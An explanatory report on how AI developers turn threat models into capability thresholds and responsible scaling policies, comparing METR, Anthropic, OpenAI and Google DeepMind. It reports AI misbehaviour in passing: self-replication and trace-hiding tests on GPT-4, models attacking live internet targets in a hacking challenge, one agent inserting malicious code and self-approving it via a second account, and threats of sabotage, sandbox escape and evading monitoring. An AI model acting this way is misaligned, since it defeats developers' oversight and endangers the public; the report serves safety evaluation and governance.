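# Capability evaluation built on threat models, and its link to responsible scaling policies

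## How capability tests and company safety policies came to be linked

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Since 2023, many have also published rules for what they will do when a test reveals such an ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve sets of these rules, calls them frontier safety policies, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

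"Severe" means very large here. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of the scale. Developers want to identify the risk of such harms before one occurs, so they look for the abilities a model would need to have before one could happen.

### From a feared harm to a decision

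METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons, the easiest example, to show how the parts fit together. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In 2023 it was still a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and was called ARC Evals.

The reasoning starts with a threat model, a written account of how a specific severe harm could happen, including who acts, what steps they take, and where AI makes a difference. METR's threat model was roughly that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and might cause a pandemic with it. Most people lack that expertise, but a future language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could supply it by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

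The account has to be this specific because attackers need more than expertise. OpenAI pointed out in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that export controls and licensing often make the materials and laboratory equipment hard to get. If a lack of equipment stops most attackers, a model that explains protocols well adds less danger than it seems to.

A developer uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared in 2025, a model reaches one threshold if it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Each part of this threshold comes from a threat model. The novice is the actor, the known threat is the harm, and the comparison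 with 2021 isolates the difference that AI makes.

The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. A developer might give some novices access to the model and others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. Or it might ask biologists to grade the model's answers on the steps where an amateur would get stuck. No developer has volunteers build a weapon, so every such test is a proxy, and somebody has to judge how good a proxy it is. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies often ask which tests can serve as proxies for each threshold.

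Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. In METR's example, the developer must keep users from getting help with bioweapons, by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting what people can do with it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can train the model to stop refusing.

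The developer's next step depends on which safeguard is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no further models with such abilities until its security improves. If it can prevent both, it can keep offering the model, which METR saw good reason to want because the same abilities would probably help medical research. A promise to adopt stated safeguards or pause once a model reaches a stated ability is called an if-then commitment, and a frontier safety policy is largely a collection of these commitments.

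All of this concerns what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its overseers but never try. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing for both, but their rule of thumb for danger is based on ability. Under that rule, a developer treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The assumption of misuse is reasonable because someone with bad intentions will eventually use a widely available model. The assumption that a model will act against its developer's intentions is more contestable, and to assess that risk a developer also needs evidence about the model's inclinations.

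### How these tests differ from benchmarks

The makers of a general benchmark choose a subject or skill, such as biology or programming, collect questions on it, and rank models by their scores. A high score shows that a model is good at biology questions, but not whether a student using it could carry out a difficult laboratory procedure. The benchmark also doesn't define a score above which anyone should worry. In METR's own paper on its early tests, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) likewise argued that benchmarks reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

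When testers start from the harm they fear, that harm determines whose performance they must measure, on which task, and against what help that person would have had anyway. The format of the test matters less. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with LAB-Bench, an openly available biology benchmark, alongside trials with novices and tasks on acquiring pathogens. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores in their policies. A benchmark can serve this purpose if someone has used the threat model to argue that a model scoring below a certain mark lacks the relevant ability.

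A drawback of starting from the harm is that testers look only for harms somebody has already described. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers cannot fully anticipate before release how a model will behave among real users, who find new ways to apply and prompt it. They recommended that developers keep monitoring the model after release and design new tests based on what they see. They also set aside harms that depend mostly on how an AI system interacts with wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about those.

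### From the first tests to the Seoul commitments

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to several versions of the model. The evaluators were interested in one danger, that an AI system could sustain itself by acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new circumstances. They named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. METR wrote later that year that such a system might spread like an unusually flexible computer worm, and might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of people supported it.

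A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and a language model account, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person (sending a deceptive message to obtain information such as passwords), setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of the program's activity.

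OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, but acknowledged that this finding was limited. ARC's evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). They also never had the version that OpenAI deployed, which could take in longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the deployed version before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

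ARC Evals tested Anthropic's Claude in the same period. Kinniment and colleagues described the fuller set of experiments, in which they gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. An agent is a model equipped with tools so that it can act. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers did not rule out that the next generation of models could complete the harder ones.

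An outside team could therefore check a model for one specific danger, at least roughly, but that did not settle what a developer should do about the result. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities described which decisions the results should affect. After a worrying result, a developer could delay or pause a training run, change the terms of a release or stop it, and tighten security. Meanwhile, ARC Evals was working on a scheme that a single company could adopt alone. Painter dates the idea to early 2023 and credits METR, with advice from Paul Christiano and others.

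METR defined a responsible scaling policy (RSP) as a statement of what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. METR asked for five components: limits on capability, the protections needed, evaluation procedures, a planned response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability for following the policy.

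METR's main argument was that people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on an RSP. People who expect catastrophe would get a halt if the tests found dangerous abilities, while people who think the fears are overblown should expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue. This argument depends on the quality of the tests, because development would also continue if they missed a dangerous ability. METR acknowledged this weakness, writing that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. It also did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, and it reworded its page in October 2023 after readers worried that the page might suggest otherwise.

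Painter adds an organizational reason. Managers tend to see model development as essential to the firm, and security and safety as nice to have. Once the firm has promised to stop at a threshold unless its safeguards are ready, slow safety work can delay the next model, so managers hire for it. Painter has seen this happen at companies. This is useful testimony, but it comes from an adviser who helps write the policies rather than from measurement.

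Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company has revised it repeatedly, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 as the latest in November 2026.

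OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind derived its thresholds from threat models. As *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes, its researchers study the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then determine the minimum ability a model would need to play a part. They also planned "early warning evaluations" to alert the company when a model approaches that level. Other developers have similar arrangements. The alert is set off at an early warning threshold, which is easier to reach than the capability threshold so that there is time to respond.

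The AI Seoul Summit opened four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, with voluntary commitments from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not already published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

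These terms are looser than METR's proposal. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards it has in place or the setting in which people use the model, so a signatory can comply without setting any capability threshold. When METR compared the twelve published policies in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16. Six of the 20, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These commitments are voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds.

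### Who does what

Developers write the threat models and the policies, run most of the tests, put safeguards in place and decide whether to release the model. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for a developer's own testing, because its researchers know how the model was built and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. This creates a conflict of interest, since the company that interprets the results also wants to sell the model.

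Independent evaluators test models with or without the developer's cooperation, and some also review developers' own risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's published evaluations, which run from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its methods changed considerably over that period. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It also advises many of them on writing their policies, so it is less of an outsider than "independent" might suggest.

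Testing a model differs from auditing it. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "audit" only for an independent evaluation meant to inform a judgement about whether the model is safe to deploy or train. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the 2023 tests as informal pilots.

Government institutes are the third kind of body. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* summarises its three functions as testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between national and international bodies. Governments also help choose thresholds. The companies at Seoul agreed to take input from them, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe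 AI risks* records that the countries present agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own.

### The order of the work

Developers first choose which threats deserve attention and write each one down as a threat model. They set capability thresholds from these models, then write the policy that states what a test result will trigger. In practice they go back and forth between these steps. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as late as May 2026, so that the threshold more closely matched the threat model the company was worried about.

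The next step is testing, which for weapons and cyberattacks mostly means asking what a model adds to a human attacker's abilities. For automated AI research and loss of control (when people can no longer rein in an AI system), testers ask what a model can do by itself. They have to run both kinds of test well enough to support a conclusion, because a model that fails a badly run test may still have the ability. The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Outside reviewers check the reasoning behind that decision, and governments need the evidence in a form they can use.

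## Choosing the threats and writing them down as threat models

Developers can imagine far more harms than they can test for, so they choose a few. In its *Risk Report* (2026), a public account of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces stronger safeguards and analyses than spreading attention across many, and that some of the work carries over to other risks.

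### How OpenAI and Anthropic select threats

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI calls the areas it watches most closely Tracked Categories. An area has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the AI ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
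4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same result at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model for each. Developers rarely have outsiders validate their threat models.

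Areas that fall short can become Research Categories, for which OpenAI continues to develop threat models and tests. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for in 2023. OpenAI had previously tracked autonomous replication and adaptation under a broader category, Model Autonomy, but decided that the threat model was not mature enough.

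Anthropic's criteria are looser. It looks for threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood, and sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. AI must have a clear role in creating the risk. Anthropic also compares scenarios with history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would arrive with little warning, which makes prevention more important.

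Four threats came out of this process: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems inside powerful organisations, and automated research and development.

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for threats where AI makes a real difference to the risk, and both leave out harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, which Anthropic studies separately. They differ most over measurement. OpenAI will not track a danger until it can test for it, which keeps the policy enforceable but could leave a serious danger off the main list because nobody has found a good test. Anthropic has no such rule, and it kept novel weapons on its list while calling the threat model inherently uncertain.

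Anthropic and OpenAI also treat sabotage differently. A model that quietly corrupted safety research would not directly kill anyone, but Anthropic includes sabotage because it could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. OpenAI treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a Research Category, a label it also uses for abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken its other protections.

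### The dispute over cyberattacks

OpenAI tracks cyberattacks. Anthropic has no core threat model for them, and studies attackers' use of AI through its Threat Intelligence research instead.

The criteria may explain this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and past cyberattacks have done far less harm than that. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. These were plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever, and even NotPetya did less than a tenth of the damage that OpenAI counts as severe. John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, made the same point about low historical damages in Transformer's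 *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also lists cyberattacks among the overrated AI risks in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

A much larger attack is possible in principle. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Such a blackout would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

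Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, calls the omission of cyberattacks odd. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

The August report gives this objection some support. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, cyber had no chapter or rating but drove more of the changes than any other subject. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug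 fix, using a second account to approve the change. Mainly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk (the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

Classifying the incidents as misalignment is defensible, since nobody had told the models to attack those targets. But the incidents also illustrate a reason to track cyber capabilities. OpenAI points out that a model able to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) or get past monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. That argument holds despite the low damages from past attacks, because the past attackers were not AI systems inside the companies that had to control them.

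Anthropic did act on cyber risk without a formal category. After pre-release tests showed a leap in offensive ability, it limited Mythos 5 to invited users and built stronger safeguards for Fable 5, which has the same weights but was released generally. The practical disagreement is therefore over whether developers should commit to rules in advance. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI already had a written cyber threshold. Outsiders could therefore compare its decision with a published rule, which they could not do for Anthropic's decision, however cautious it was.

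### What goes into a threat model

After choosing a threat, a developer has to describe it in enough detail for someone to build a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process for cyberattacks that typically begins with analysts identifying the worst outcomes by studying precedents such as NotPetya and consulting experts. The analysts also state their assumptions about what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, what different attackers can do (from novices to the best-organised hacking groups), and which weaknesses and intentions are in scope.

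The result should name an actor, the actor's resources, the steps to the harm, the step that now stops most attempts, and the harm itself. Anthropic's policy contains a compact example in its entry on novel chemical and biological weapons, which breaks down like this:

| Part | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Actor | A team of a kind that could realistically exist among real attackers |
| Resources | For example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes |
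| Steps | The whole path from designing a weapon to deploying it |
| What stops most attempts | Scarce expertise: the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Harm | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

As its baseline, Anthropic uses a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

When the AI system is itself the actor, its resources are the access and trust that people give it. In its February account of sabotage, Anthropic judged serious harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely review what they do. It judged the harm highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. Human review limits this threat in much the way that scarce expertise limits the weapons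 threat, so evaluators need to know whether a model could get past it.

### Why tests should aim at the hardest step

Suppose an attacker must complete all four steps of an attack. In this invented example, the chances of completing the steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, each assuming the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Multiplying them gives the chance of completing the whole attack, 0.005, or one in 200.

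| Change (invented numbers) | Calculation | Chance of success | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.005 | – |
| AI raises step three to 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 times |
| AI raises step one to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.009 | 1.8 times |

Even perfect help with step one could only double the overall chance of success, because half of attempts already get past that step. Perfect help with step three could multiply the chance by ten. The model that raises attackers' success rate at step one from 0.5 to 0.9 would still look impressive in a test of that step. A developer that tested only step one might therefore raise the alarm over a model that adds little, or be reassured by a model that is mediocre at step one and very good at step three.

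Evaluators still have to ask whether AI can help with the hardest step. If step three requires equipment that no chatbot can supply, its chance of success stays at 0.1 and step two becomes the better target for testing. The target can also change. Once AI has raised step three to 0.4, step two is the hardest at 0.2, and a test of step three no longer measures the main obstacle.

Some threats have no single narrow technical bottleneck. GovAI's study of the power grid found none in either of the two routes it examined, physical damage to equipment and a cascading blackout. The main constraint seemed to be running the operation as a whole. For a threat like that, evaluators would learn little from testing one hacking skill and would need to see whether a model could help complete a long operation.

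Experts can also disagree about which obstacle matters. Anthropic narrowed its threat model for novel weapons to AI that substitutes for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. If an attacker found a method that didn't require this expertise, a test of whether AI can replace it would miss the threat.

### Putting numbers on the chain

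Most published threat models describe risk only in words. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to quantify it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They argue that a policy built on capability thresholds never measures risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is enough.

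Their estimate for each kind of attack has four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The risk model divides an attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Every factor in the model is first estimated for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in Cybench or BountyBench, two cyber benchmarks. These estimates link a benchmark score to attackers and damage.

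Murray and colleagues collected the estimates through a modified Delphi study, in which experts give their estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine scenarios. For larger-scale estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Each expert gives a best guess and a range, which the researchers turn into probability distributions. A Monte Carlo simulation then samples a value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach, which draws on established practice in other safety-critical industries.

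In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. Of the 14 tactics in the catalogue, AI seemed to help most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. If the method is sound, the estimates for 2025 probably understate the present risk, because models have improved a good deal since.

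Its soundness is hard to judge because the estimates reflect what experts believe, not counts of attacks. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. That makes sense, since a probability cannot exceed one and the number of attackers has no such limit, but the widest disagreements carry through to the total. The estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the harder tasks are where developers most need guidance about future models.

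The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often lower. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. This matters because the method relies on simulated experts to scale up, and a language model's narrower ranges may reflect misplaced confidence.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue for publishing them because a specific number lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may have very different figures in mind, but they can argue about an estimate of how many more attackers AI will create. Few others have tried to produce such estimates so far. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes only a small number of publications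 as the basis for this kind of work.

### Threats that nobody has listed

Careful analysis of the threats on a developer's list cannot show that the list is complete. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies and found that most earned close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy promises. OpenAI's first framework did include a workstream for "unknown unknowns", to find and add new categories of risk.

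A developer can list a threat and still miss some of the ways it could arise. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. Such acceleration could contribute to the harm Anthropic feared, so a finding that full automation was far off did not rule out that harm.

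The objection matters most when a developer uses its list to argue that total risk is low. In August 2026 Anthropic named eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including corrupting the training data of future models and escaping to outside computers. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divided the total risk into three parts: naturally emerging misalignment that does harm through one of the eight pathways, naturally emerging misalignment that does harm some other way, and misalignment that someone engineers deliberately. Anthropic then had to argue that each part was low. The post calls the argument for the second part unsatisfying, because it amounted to saying that Anthropic had tried hard and these were the pathways it could think of.

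Mowshowitz objected more fundamentally, comparing the list to test questions that the developer has seen in advance. Anthropic prepared for the eight dangers it thought of, so its success with those is little evidence of how it would handle a danger it has not prepared for. Mowshowitz's example was a chain of failures at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the harm along the way was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. Anthropic's February threat model had covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but by Mowshowitz's account the August version excluded honest mistakes.

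The best answer from defenders of explicit threat models is that some evidence applies to pathways nobody has listed. Anthropic used such evidence in its pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. If both are true, most forms of sabotage are unlikely, including unforeseen ones. Anthropic did not consider this general evidence sufficient, so it also examined individual pathways, because doing so can reveal weaknesses that general evidence does not show.

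This answer is reasonable for sabotage, but it gets weaker as models improve. The August argument relies heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would expose them. If models do have these capabilities, the evidence about both listed and unlisted pathways becomes much less reliable. The answer also barely addresses misuse, because a person with dangerous goals can still find a new use for a model that has no such goals.

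In 2024 Anthropic changed its testing rules to require a positive argument that a model is far enough from each capability threshold. It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, and it made the change partly because those tests might miss emerging risks. Evaluators can now add a test when they notice something new, but someone still has to notice it, and the argument still concerns thresholds that the company has already written.

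## Setting capability thresholds

To get a threshold from a threat model, a developer has to decide how much AI help with the hardest step is too much. In the invented four-step attack above, an AI model that raised the chance of completing the third step from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the attacker's overall chance of success, and one that raised it to 0.4 would quadruple it. The threat model can't determine which increase should be the threshold, because that depends on how much extra risk the developer is willing to accept.

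Most developers state their capability thresholds in words. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, so the published threshold only summarized what its staff were looking for.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and sabotage

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

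Most of these clauses narrow the threshold. Help that only an expert could use doesn't count, and neither does help with a small-scale poisoning. The "and" before "deploy" also narrows it. Anthropic's 2025 policy had "and" in its main table but "or" in its appendix, and under the "or" wording a model could cross the threshold by helping with a single stage. The current policy has only "and".

"Significantly" is the hardest word to apply. In 2025 Anthropic explained it by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current entry for known weapons includes no such comparison, so evaluators have to choose their own.

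A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It need not know everything a leading specialist knows, as long as the team can get the same result. The team must be able to get from design to dissemination, so a model that is excellent at design but no help with the other steps would not qualify. Under the equivalent 2025 threshold, a model had to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Nobody can run either comparison directly, but the newer one at least specifies whose work the model has to replace.

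Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act independently and covertly. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a better one.

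### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels in each category. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For cyberattacks, the levels work like this:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General test | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | The model poses a qualitatively new threat |
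| One way to qualify | It automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | It devises and carries out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| Another way | It automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | It finds and develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention |

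A model at the High level lets attackers do more of what they already do. A Critical model must defeat stronger defences with less direction, and either invent the attack strategy itself or find flaws across many systems that the software's makers don't yet know about (using such a flaw is called a zero-day exploit).

The word "many" in the threshold leaves room for judgement. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the company's first Critical designation, the main expert-led evidence came from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had to judge that success on these two targets, together with benchmark results, indicated an ability that would carry over to many critical systems. This inference seems reasonable and cautious, but the threshold's wording did not require it.

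Companies use the same level names for different capabilities. OpenAI classifies a model as High if it helps novices make known biological weapons. Under the Microsoft policy excerpted in METR's comparison, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver such a weapon. OpenAI reserves Critical in biology for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention once connected to equipment.

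### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has five critical capability levels. It was still the newest edition in September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Three of the levels concern misuse:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.
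- For cyberattacks, the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm at the same scale.
- For harmful manipulation, the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result. Google calls this level exploratory.

The other two concern AI research and appear in a table below.

Google ties its misuse thresholds to expected harm, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe skills. Google's approach stays closer to the purpose of thresholds, since a skill matters only if it leads to damage. But no test of a model measures expected harm, so evaluators also need to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed. Experts disagreed widely about such quantities in the risk modelling described earlier. Google's framework also doesn't specify the reference scenarios or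 quantify "severe", so outsiders would struggle to determine independently whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Models meet it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost, or if they produce "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

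Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with effective scale-up, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A developer that doubles this rate makes two years of progress in one. Because the gains compound, its yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

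The 2025 version used a larger baseline. Anthropic multiplied the annual growth factors for computing power (4.2), algorithmic efficiency (2.8) and improvements made after the main training (3) to get about 35-fold growth a year. The square of 35 is 1,225, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000.

Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because research labour is only one input to progress. We can show this by extending Anthropic's example to assume that researchers produce the gains in algorithms, while growth in computing power depends on buying chips and continues at threefold a year.

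| Pace of algorithmic progress | Computing power | Algorithms | Total in a year | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Doubled | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Tripled | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Even if doubling researchers' productivity doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the overall rate would rise by only half. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. The effect of higher productivity could be smaller still, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments and may have to wait for it.

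A doubling crosses the threshold only if much of it plausibly comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from other causes such as extra staff or chips, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. These conditions tie the threshold to the feared outcome, AI that speeds up its own improvement. They also make the threshold hard to apply, because a company has to work out what caused its own progress.

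### Ability or observed effect

All three companies define the automation of AI research partly by what a model could do and partly by how the pace of progress has changed.

| Developer | Ability | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Observed or expected rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
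| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

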